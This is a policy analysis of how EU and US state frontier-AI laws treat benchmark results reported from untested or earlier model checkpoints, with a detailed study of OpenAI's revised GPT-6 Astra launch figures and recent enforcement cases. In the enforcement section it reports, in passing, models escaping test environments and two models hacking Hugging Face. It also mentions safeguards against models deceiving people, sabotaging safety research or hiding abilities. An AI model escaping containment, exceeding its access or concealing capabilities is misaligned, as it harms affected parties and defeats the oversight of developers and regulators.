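The public sees much less than the AI Office does. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies should publish summaries of their Model Reports when needed to reduce risks, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Companies must keep detailed records of their risk management for at least ten years. If a released model later causes harm, regulators should therefore be able to find out which checkpoint the company tested, even if the company never told its customers.

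### What the three state laws have in common

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk (2026). Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026.

The three laws cover nearly the same companies. California's law, according to the National Law Review, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The most demanding duties apply only to large developers.

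SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (Goodwin, 2025). New York and Illinois use almost the same words. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer's report to include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its safety framework.

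The list includes a release date but not the test date or the checkpoint the developer tested. The original 2018 model card template did have an entry for the version. Developers can put the required information in a system card or model card, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) confirms for California, so companies that already publish detailed cards do not need to change much.

A company with less than $500 million in revenue does not have to report any test results under these provisions. A California State Assembly analysis lists this lighter reporting requirement among the changes lawmakers made to SB 53 before passing it.

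New York and Illinois do not define "substantially modified", but they require each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. The company therefore decides which updates count as substantial, though outsiders can at least read its criteria. Both states also legally require large developers to follow their own frameworks.

A voluntary promise can therefore become binding. If a company writes in its framework that it will name the checkpoint behind each result, or repeat automated tests on the release version, the state's attorney general can enforce that promise. But a cautious lawyer would advise the company to promise less. All large developers must describe how they incorporate industry best practices. These could in time include STREAM, but developers can meet the requirement without adopting STREAM's criterion on the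 model version.

In New York and Illinois, giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so sending a checkpoint to METR or Apollo would not trigger a report. Announcing scores for a model that nobody can use, as OpenAI did with o3 in December 2024, would not trigger one either. Offering a limited preview to paying customers probably would, because the laws cover making a model available to any third party for use.

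### Misleading statements

All three laws prohibit frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. They also prohibit large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. California lawmakers added this exception while the bill was under debate, according to the Assembly's analysis. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on GreaterWrong, quotes the prohibition and notes the same exception.

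This prohibition could apply to a test result that doesn't say which version of the model was tested, because even an accurate statement can mislead. If a developer writes that a model scored below a dangerous level, readers will assume that the score belongs to the model they can use. But the statement must concern catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a serious threat to more than 50 people or a billion dollars' worth of property from a single incident. A hacking or biology score could qualify, but Meta's leaderboard rating for Llama 4 almost certainly would not, nor would a mathematics score from a preview that used far more compute than customers could buy.

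### What the public and regulators see

| Law | Published by large developers | Sent to the state |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, transparency reports | Summaries of risk from internal use, reports of serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same, plus a summary of each audit and a redacted audit report | The same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |

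Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In New York and Illinois, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer could argue that an account of the training between two checkpoints is a trade secret, though that argument would be hard to make for a checkpoint's name or date.

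The summaries of internal use may give regulators information about model versions that the public never hears of. In California, large developers send these summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule (Morrison Foerster, 2025). If a company's staff used an early checkpoint for months before release, the company's risk assessment of that checkpoint could reach the state without appearing in the system card.

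### Audits in Illinois

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, this requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

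An auditor with this access could compare the dates in the test logs with the date training ended, which readers of a system card cannot do. The law does not require auditors to make this comparison, and how much they must check is somewhat unclear. The Act refers to compliance with "this Section", which includes the transparency reports and the ban on misleading statements. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit more narrowly, as one of the Act's framework requirements. An auditor who took the narrower view might confirm that the company had followed its risk assessment procedures without checking whether its published results described the released model.

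It is also unclear when transparency reports become mandatory. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Large developers need a framework from 2028, but the paragraph on transparency reports has no start date. The reports could therefore be required from 2027, although large developers would then have to summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois did not yet require. The timing makes little practical difference to companies that already publish the same report for California.

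Two smaller provisions of the Act would help people check developers' claims. One requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier to notice when a company publishes the same score for two versions. The other encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

Another Illinois bill, introduced in February 2026, would have excused a developer from publishing a report on a new model if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference in capabilities or serious risks between that model and one it had already evaluated. This rule on reusing earlier results was clearer than anything in SB 315, but it would have let the developer rely on its own expectations without testing them. SB 315 has no such exemption, so a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report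 even if the model closely resembles an old one.

### A checkpoint tested three weeks before release

To see how these rules would work together, suppose that a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and releases it in Europe and the United States in March 2028. Three weeks before the release, the company tests a checkpoint on a biology benchmark. The checkpoint scores 44%, below the company's 50% threshold for stronger safeguards. The company then trains the model further, mainly to make it better at following instructions. It publishes the 44% in the system card under the released model's name and does not mention the checkpoint.

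| Rule | Must the company identify the checkpoint? | Must it test the release version? |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Yes, to earn any credit for the version | No, but full credit requires an estimate of the difference |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear for each individual result | Probably, if the extra training undermines its earlier assessment |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Not expressly, but silence could be misleading | Unclear |
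| SB 315 | As in California and New York | As in California and New York, but an auditor could check |

Under STREAM, the company would get no points for the model version but could still do well on the other criteria. It could fix this by naming the checkpoint and explaining how much it expects the extra training to have changed the evaluation score, but nobody can compel it to do so.

In Europe, the company would have to justify the release to the AI Office if it had signed the Code. Its case depends on a margin of only six points, which the extra training could easily erase if the checkpoint had lost points by misreading questions. The company would need either a convincing estimate or a new test, and rerunning an automated benchmark would probably take less time than defending the estimate. If the company had not signed, it would still need to document its tests under the Act.

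In all three states, the company must publish the results of its assessments of risk "from the frontier model". On one reading, the 44% result from the earlier checkpoint qualifies. The laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the computing power used to train a frontier model, which suggests that the checkpoint and the release version are the same model at different stages. On a second reading, the result qualifies only if it is reliable evidence about the release version, because the company must report on the particular model it is deploying and the public needs to know that model's risks. The second reading fits the purpose of the laws better, but a company could reasonably defend the first.

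The ban on misleading statements depends more on what the company knew:

| What the company did after the extra training | How the ban would probably apply |
|---|---|
| Repeated the test, scored 45% and published the 44% | No violation, since the difference is too small to matter |
| Did not repeat the test, but had good evidence that the change was minor | Protected by the exception for good faith |
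| Did not repeat the test, although other scores had risen sharply | Disputable, because its silence may not have been reasonable |
| Repeated the test, scored 52% and published the 44% | Very likely a violation |

The exception gives companies a reason not to repeat tests, because a company that never repeats a test cannot be caught hiding a worse result. The requirement that the statement be reasonable limits this incentive. A company that knew its model had improved greatly at other tasks would struggle to explain why it let readers assume that nothing had changed in biology. But outsiders would first have to learn what the company knew, and in California and New York they would probably need a whistleblower or an investigation.

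In Illinois, the auditor might find the mismatch, but possibly only months after customers started using the model. The company would have to publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. The auditor would still need to decide whether a missing label was a material deviation from the law, which again raises the question of what counts as a result "from the frontier model".

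Transparency reports could remove most of this doubt with one more entry, next to the release date, stating which version the developer tested and whether it was identical to the one deployed. Arena already requires written confirmation of this before it publishes an early leaderboard rating, so on this point the three states set a lower standard for tests of catastrophic risk than Arena sets for a ranking based on users' preferences. New York may be able to add the entry most easily. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, note that the law gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which might be able to require the entry without waiting for the legislature.

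## The changing figures in the GPT-6 Astra launch, September 2026

These laws hardly apply to ordinary benchmark scores, so a developer can usually revise the figures in a launch post without telling anyone. OpenAI did so several times in the days after it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Outsiders know about the changes because Forlini compared copies of the page from a web archive for Fortune.

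### What changed, and when

OpenAI first sent journalists an embargoed draft that listed Astra's score as 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported that score and one of 57.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, but OpenAI soon replaced both figures.

OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern Time, then took it down. The first archived copy dates from 2:23 p.m. and the fifth from 3:11 p.m. OpenAI shared the link at 3:32 p.m. and Sam Altman shared it at 3:50 p.m., but readers got an error message. By 5:20 p.m. the page was back, with changes on five benchmarks. OpenAI first told Fortune that a bug in its publishing software had caused the withdrawal, then that an internet outage had, and finally that it could not disclose the reason. It said the reason was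 unrelated to the benchmark figures.

Some figures had changed again by the evening of 4 September, when Forlini's article appeared, and others by 5 September, the date of a saved copy of OpenAI's page:

| Model and test | First post | Republished post | 4 September | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, internal hallucination test (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
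| GPT-5.6 Sol, exploits for recent flaws | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
| Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, HealthBench Professional | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, HealthBench Professional | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

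When OpenAI republished the post, four of the eight figures in the table moved in Astra's favour and four moved in favour of a model Astra was competing with or replacing. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the news site The Next Web, concludes that the changes mostly favoured Astra. That is true of the most striking changes, but not of all eight taken together.

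Most of the changes were also short-lived. By 5 September the only ones left were Astra's extra 0.2 points on Terminal-Bench and the two Claude models' gains of 1.5 and 1.9 points on HealthBench Professional, a set of health questions. The remaining changes slightly favoured Anthropic overall. However, the figures most favourable to Astra were online on the first evening, when many of the post's readers probably saw it.

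### An earlier draft on the Hong Kong page

On 10 September, the Hong Kong version of OpenAI's launch post still had several tables that look like they came from an earlier draft. One score had a question mark after it, and the text included a reminder to add a link. If they did come from a draft, this version shows some of what OpenAI changed before publishing the first English post.

Several of the changes were unfavourable to Astra, and a company seeking only better numbers would have had no reason to make them. Astra's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online, fell from 92.1% to 91.5%, and it lost about half a point on each of two science benchmarks. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 68.8% to 73.7%, which left Astra only 0.4 points ahead.

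The HealthBench figures look worse for OpenAI. The draft gives Fable 5.1 a score of 62.1%, only 1.3 points behind Astra. In the first English post the score was 56.6%, and it later rose to 58.1%. Forlini counts that rise in Anthropic's favour, but it recovered only about a quarter of the earlier loss. OpenAI says in a footnote that it tested all the Claude models itself, and the draft may have used somebody else's results. The older Fable 5 stayed at 60.9% throughout and so ended up ahead of its successor. OpenAI may never have retested it, although the same footnote is attached to its score.

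OpenAI also changed which benchmarks it showed. The draft includes Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Astra scored 86.7%, below Sol's 88.8% and Fable 5.1's 91.4%. The English post shows only version 4.0, where Astra leads. There was a good technical reason to prefer the newer version, since scores near 90% leave little room to tell models apart. OpenAI dropped one of Astra's best comparisons too. On BenchCAD, a test of reconstructing 3D objects in code, Astra led Fable 5.1 by 45 points without tools, but the final table shows only the results with a Python tool, where the lead was under 12 points.

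### What one problem is worth

The changes on FrontierMath Tier 4 are easier to interpret because the test is small. According to Epoch AI, the corrected edition has 43 problems, of which two are public, and its published scores normally refer to the private ones. That leaves 41, so each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points and the scores become whole numbers:

| Score | Problems solved out of 41 | Model and version of the page |
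|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 40 | Astra, in every version |
| 90.2% | 37 | Fable 5, Japanese and Thai pages of 10 September |
| 87.8% | 36 | Fable 5.1, first post and 5 September |
| 83% | 34 | Fable 5.1, 4 September; Sol, first post and later |
| 80.5% | 33 | Sol, republished post |
| 78% | 32 | Fable 5.1, republished post |

The scores fit a total of 41 problems well enough to be confident in that number. No whole number of correct answers out of all 43 problems gives 97.6% or 87.8%. One score is slightly off, since 34 out of 41 is 82.9% and OpenAI's table has 83.0%. Someone probably rounded the score to a whole percentage before adding the decimal.

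Fable 5.1's reported score therefore fell by four problems within an afternoon, rose by two by the next day, and returned to 36 the day after that. Forlini may also have misread the table on 4 September, since 83% was Sol's score. The return to exactly 36 suggests that OpenAI restored the original result instead of retesting the model. The older Fable 5's score also changed, from 36 in the English copy of 5 September to 37 in OpenAI's Japanese version five days later.

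An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run. This explanation fits Sol's drop of one problem but is less convincing for Fable 5.1, whose score fell by almost ten points. An unfinished checkpoint can't explain that fall either, because Anthropic had already released the model.

Sampling error gives a rough idea of how much scores on such a small test can vary. If the 41 problems are a random sample of the hard problems a model might meet, a score of *p* has a standard error of

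√(*p*(1 − *p*)/41).

The standard error for a score of 87.8% is 5.1 points, so the 95% margin is about ±10 points. The drop to 78% is just within that margin.

But this margin is too wide for comparing two runs, because both use the same problems. The score changes between runs only on problems that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Suppose that Fable 5.1 always solves 30 of the problems, never solves three, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other eight. It would solve 34 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.4 problems, or 3.4 points. Two runs would differ by four or more problems about 8% of the time. A swing as large as the one in OpenAI's table is therefore unusual but possible without any change to the model or the test.

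For one evening, the change in OpenAI's table turned Astra's inconclusive lead over Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model, into a clear one. Suppose Astra solved every problem that Fable solved, plus some that Fable did not. If the two models were equally good, Fable would have been just as likely as Astra to be the one that solved each extra problem. With a lead of four, the same model would solve all four extra problems 2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 12.5% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck. With a lead of eight, this would happen only 2 × (1/2)<sup>8</sup> = 0.8% of the time.

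### A test of unknown size

Readers cannot do the same calculation for the hallucination test, which appears to measure how often a model makes misleading claims about what it can do. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford University, told Forlini that the system card provides "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items.

Whether the change from 4.2% to 2% was trivial depends on the number of test items. With 100 items, the change would amount to about two answers, but with 1,000 it would be 22, which is hard to attribute to chance. The change would be statistically significant at the 5% level with roughly 480 items or more, assuming the two runs used separate samples.

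Sol's rate fell and recovered at the same time as Astra's. This points to a change that affected both models, such as a different grader or set of items, more than to a new checkpoint of Astra. The change also made Astra's improvement look bigger, since Sol made misleading claims 2.9 times as often as Astra in the first version and 4.7 times as often in the second. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis also found fewer hallucinations on a different test, 92% for Sol and 51% for Astra. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that Astra improved on Sol, though the size of the improvement is unclear.

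### Two explanations for one score

OpenAI published conflicting scores for Sol, Astra's predecessor, on an internal test of recent software flaws. The test has 20 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the model must turn each one into a working attack. One of Sol's scores, 5.5%, would be 1.1 flaws out of 20, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts or given partial credit. All the published scores fit 200 attempts, with 11 or 23 successes for Sol and 78 for Astra. Astra therefore succeeded about seven times as often as Sol if Sol's lower score is right, and a little over three times as often if the higher one is.

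On 4 September, OpenAI told Forlini that it might restore the 5.5% score because the 11.5% score reflected a reasoning level that customers could not buy for Sol. OpenAI did restore it, but said in the footnote in its copy of 5 September that the score was an artifact of the test's 300-turn limit, which customers using Sol's maximum setting would not face. OpenAI added that Sol had scored 11.5% "at similar settings" when it ran into fewer limits. The first explanation implies that 5.5% was the right score for customers, while the second implies that it was too low.

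Both accounts could be true if the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that was not on sale and needed fewer turns. In that case, neither figure describes the product, and the most useful figure, the score at the highest setting on sale without the turn limit, is missing. Still, the footnote gives both numbers and one possible reason for the gap, which is more than OpenAI gave for the changes on FrontierMath or the hallucination test.

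### Ordinary corrections or a search for better numbers

OpenAI said it had made the fixes so that the numbers would represent its "best estimate of available model performance". Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was not surprised by the updates, since much of the test setup is still changing shortly before a launch. Different research teams at OpenAI also calculate different metrics and send them to a central team, so errors could easily occur while that team assembled the tables.

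Forlini raises the less charitable possibility of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Reuel and Hardy said that a developer can do this very quickly and that it helps with marketing.

The evidence fits hurried editing better than a deliberate attempt to inflate the results. OpenAI reversed the most flattering changes within two days, and some of its other edits helped rivals. But Chen's explanation doesn't fully account for the changes either, because a setup that is still changing should produce new figures, and several of these returned to their original values. Someone apparently replaced a sound result with a doubtful one just before the post reached most readers, and OpenAI has not explained why.

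Chen wants companies that revise a benchmark figure to report what changed about the assessment. This would take very little effort, and OpenAI already does something like it in Astra's system card. The card's change log records that OpenAI corrected the HealthBench results on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier tests. The log does not list the old values or make clear whether the HealthBench score in the launch post had the same fault. The launch post had no change log on 5 September, even though far more people read launch posts than system cards.

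### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The change from 98.6% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 has a simple explanation. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each of two harnesses, and published every result in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
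| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The press draft had the adapter's score at maximum effort, while the launch post had its best score at any effort. (Forlini gives the later figure as 99.99%, but OpenAI and ARC Prize both list 99.9%.)

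The much larger gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from the information carried over between moves. The Standard harness carries over only the notes the model saves, so the model has to work out much of the game again on each turn. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and summarises older material when the conversation gets too long.

OpenAI had already tried these two settings with Sol in July and described the results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With them, Sol scored 38.3% on the benchmark's public games. The right comparison is with its 13.3% on those games in the official harness, not with the 7.8% that OpenAI lists for Sol in its launch post. The settings also reduced Sol's output to about a sixth.

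Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the memory adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Every adapter run also cost less than any Standard run. Both harnesses tested the same model, unlike in the Llama 4 case, where Meta had tuned a separate variant.

ARC Prize considers both scores useful. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, so it compares developers more fairly. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. That is closer to what customers get, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex use both settings. TNW points out that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer using OpenAI's API can switch on, although Live Science describes it as inaccessible to rival developers.

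The main fault was that OpenAI's table compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score. Sol's score with the adapter can only be estimated, but it would have been about 22% if its score on the private games also rose by a factor of 2.9.

OpenAI knew about the problem and had recommended in its July article that people who compare models use tests with both settings on. Five weeks later, it compared Astra, which had both settings on, with Sol, which did not. OpenAI wrote in a footnote that Astra ran in its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but it did not name the settings, mention the 62.7%, or warn that Sol had run without them. Many readers missed the difference, including TNW's own reporters,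 who had published the 99.9% and the 7.8% side by side in their launch coverage.

### What readers could learn from the footnotes

The post has 17 footnotes and a general note below the tables. They disclose a lot, but they often omit a detail that a customer would need to reproduce a particular score.

According to the general note, every score is the maximum at any effort level. This is a reasonable way to show what a model can do, but it combines results from different settings, and the tables do not show which setting produced each score. Choosing the maximum also adds some luck, which makes it a somewhat generous "best estimate". If Astra performed equally well at three effort levels and its FrontierMath score varied between runs as much as Fable's did in the earlier example, choosing the highest of the three scores would add about 1.2 problems, or three points, on average.

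The same note does not specify which scores came from OpenAI's research environment and which from its API, although customers can repeat only the API tests. A footnote identifies the tested version of Sol as the one in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, but no footnote identifies the tested version of Astra.

Another footnote concerns FrontierCode, a coding benchmark on which Astra received a message asking for clean code that follows a project's conventions. OpenAI says that it did not optimise the message for the test and that a similar one appears in Codex, but it does not say whether the other models received a comparable message. Even with this message, Astra scored slightly below Claude Fable 5 on both versions of the benchmark.

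The HealthBench footnote omits how often the fallback model answered for Fable 5.1. Using a fallback favored Anthropic more than counting refusals as failures would have. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when another Claude model answered the prompts it refused, but dropped significantly when testers counted the refusals as failures or measured the two models separately.

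The footnotes do not identify which checkpoint of Astra OpenAI tested. When Forlini asked about the changing figures, OpenAI's spokesperson listed "exact checkpoint" first among the sources of variation. Readers could not tell whether the scores in the tables came from more than one checkpoint. OpenAI could have stated in one line that every Astra score came from the release version, or marked the scores that did not.

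### After September

ARC Prize promised in September to publish the scores from both harnesses with clear labels, and did so for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the announcement that Mowshowitz reproduces, the model scored 100.0% with the adapter for $4,100 and 70.3% with the Standard harness for $24,200. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.2% with the adapter and 54.9% with the Standard harness. The Standard harness now distinguishes strong models better, since the two models' scores differ by about 15 points on it and by less than 2 with the adapter.

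OpenAI's launch graphs for the 6.2 models plotted scores against cost instead of giving only a maximum score, so customers could see roughly what each level of performance would cost. Mowshowitz notes that the maximum scores of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were similar in most of the graphs, but that OpenAI's models reached any given score much more cheaply. He thought OpenAI had selected the graphs to make this pattern as clear as possible, and some showed only OpenAI's models.

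## Enforcement up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no authority is known to have penalised an AI developer for reporting results from a version other than the one it released. A confidential case could exist, since California's attorney general neither confirms nor denies investigations.

This is partly because OpenAI published the o1 system card in December 2024 and Meta advertised its Llama 4 leaderboard rating in April 2025, before California's SB 53 took effect and before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Only older laws against deceptive advertising applied to either case.

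News reports often don't make clear how far a case has got. Anyone can make a complaint. In an investigation, an authority gathers evidence and may find nothing wrong. A settlement ends a case by agreement, often while the company still denies the accusation. It may include a penalty, which is money paid as punishment.

| Case | Stage reached | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Complaint by a watchdog group | Missing safeguards |
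| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Complaint by British parliamentarians | Late model card |
| European Commission's questions to AI companies, 2026 | Requests for information | Training data, safety tests and incidents |
| Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies, 2026 | Investigation | Possible violations of consumer law |
| State lawsuits against OpenAI, 2026 | Pending | Safety of ChatGPT, especially for minors |
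| Workado, 2025 | Settlement | Claimed accuracy of an AI text detector |
| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | Settlement | Claimed error rate of medical software |
| GenesisAI, 2026 | Settlement with a penalty | False claims to investors |

As far as is known, none of these cases depends on which version of a model the developer tested, though Workado's comes close.

### SB 53 and the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

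Under SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The amount depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest companies that count as large, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2% of revenue.

The law does not explain how to count violations. If a system card presents twenty results from an unnamed checkpoint as results from the released model, the attorney general could argue that it contains twenty misleading statements, and the company could argue that it contains one. The law also bans misleading statements by all frontier developers, including smaller ones, but its penalty clause covers only large developers.

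The first public accusation under the law came within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI treated this coding model as High risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that framework. The framework requires extra safeguards for some dangerous models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release, but it did not allege that OpenAI had tested the wrong version.

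OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

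OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about the evidence. OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The older model's result is reasonable evidence because the newer model can probably do at least as much, but a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of the autonomy that OpenAI had in mind.

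SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI had nothing more to publish if its clarification only explained the existing rule, but if the clarification narrowed the rule, a statement in a system card was probably not enough.

If a developer's framework promises to test "the model" before release, a developer accused of testing the wrong checkpoint could also argue that a near-final checkpoint counts. That argument would be much harder to make if the framework promised to test the release version.

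The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not comment on potential or ongoing investigations. No lawsuit or penalty over the complaint is known.

A complaint about checkpoints would be harder to bring than the Midas Project's, which could draw on published documents. Evidence about an unnamed checkpoint would usually have to come from inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This probably includes people who test models for dangerous capabilities, but may not include someone who prepares ordinary benchmark tables for a launch post. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce a yearly report with anonymised, combined information from employees' reports.

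The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training. The request came after two of its models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without triggering any disclosure rule. Depending on the wording, an extension could produce official records about checkpoints that customers never use.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

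Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish its model card until weeks later. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its commitments.

The parliamentarians could embarrass Google but could not legally force it to act, because the commitments are not law. They complained about the delay, not the version tested. Today a large developer that released a new frontier model in California without a report would risk a penalty, since SB 53 requires publication no later than deployment.

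### The European Commission's requests

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its main powers are to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The 3% limit therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, far more than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

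The power to evaluate models is the most useful one for detecting reported results that come from a different version than the one released. If the Commission's AI Office tested the released model itself, it could compare its results with the developer's and ask about any large difference.

So far the AI Office has mainly requested information from companies. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The other covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced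 models.

It is not entirely clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler notes that these were titled "Simple request for information". Under the AI Act's rules for some AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Mondaq says that for general-purpose models, the Commission can require documents and must warn recipients of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

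Even if the Act does not require developers to state which checkpoint produced each result, the Commission could fine a company that gave a false answer when the AI Office asked which version an outside evaluator had tested.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which of them had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had answered the earlier questions and the office was still analysing their replies. She added that the Commission always starts with requests for information but could also open investigations.

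According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also set up channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on other developers' models. These companies may be the best placed to notice when a model performs differently from its published results, because they can repeat a published test through the API and have a commercial reason to care if the model does much worse.

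### The American rule on advertising claims

In the United States, a company must have evidence for any objective claim about its products when it makes the claim. "98% accurate" is an objective claim, while "a delightful assistant" is too vague to test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, enforces this rule under section 5 of the FTC Act. It can act against an unsupported claim without proving it false.

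This rule is broader than SB 53. It applies to companies of any size, and to coding scores as well as claims about biological weapons. A company can also break it by making a claim without adequate evidence, even if it sincerely believes the claim.

The FTC applied the rule to an AI model in its case against Workado, which advertised its tool for distinguishing AI-generated text from human writing as 98% accurate. In its April 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, where random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

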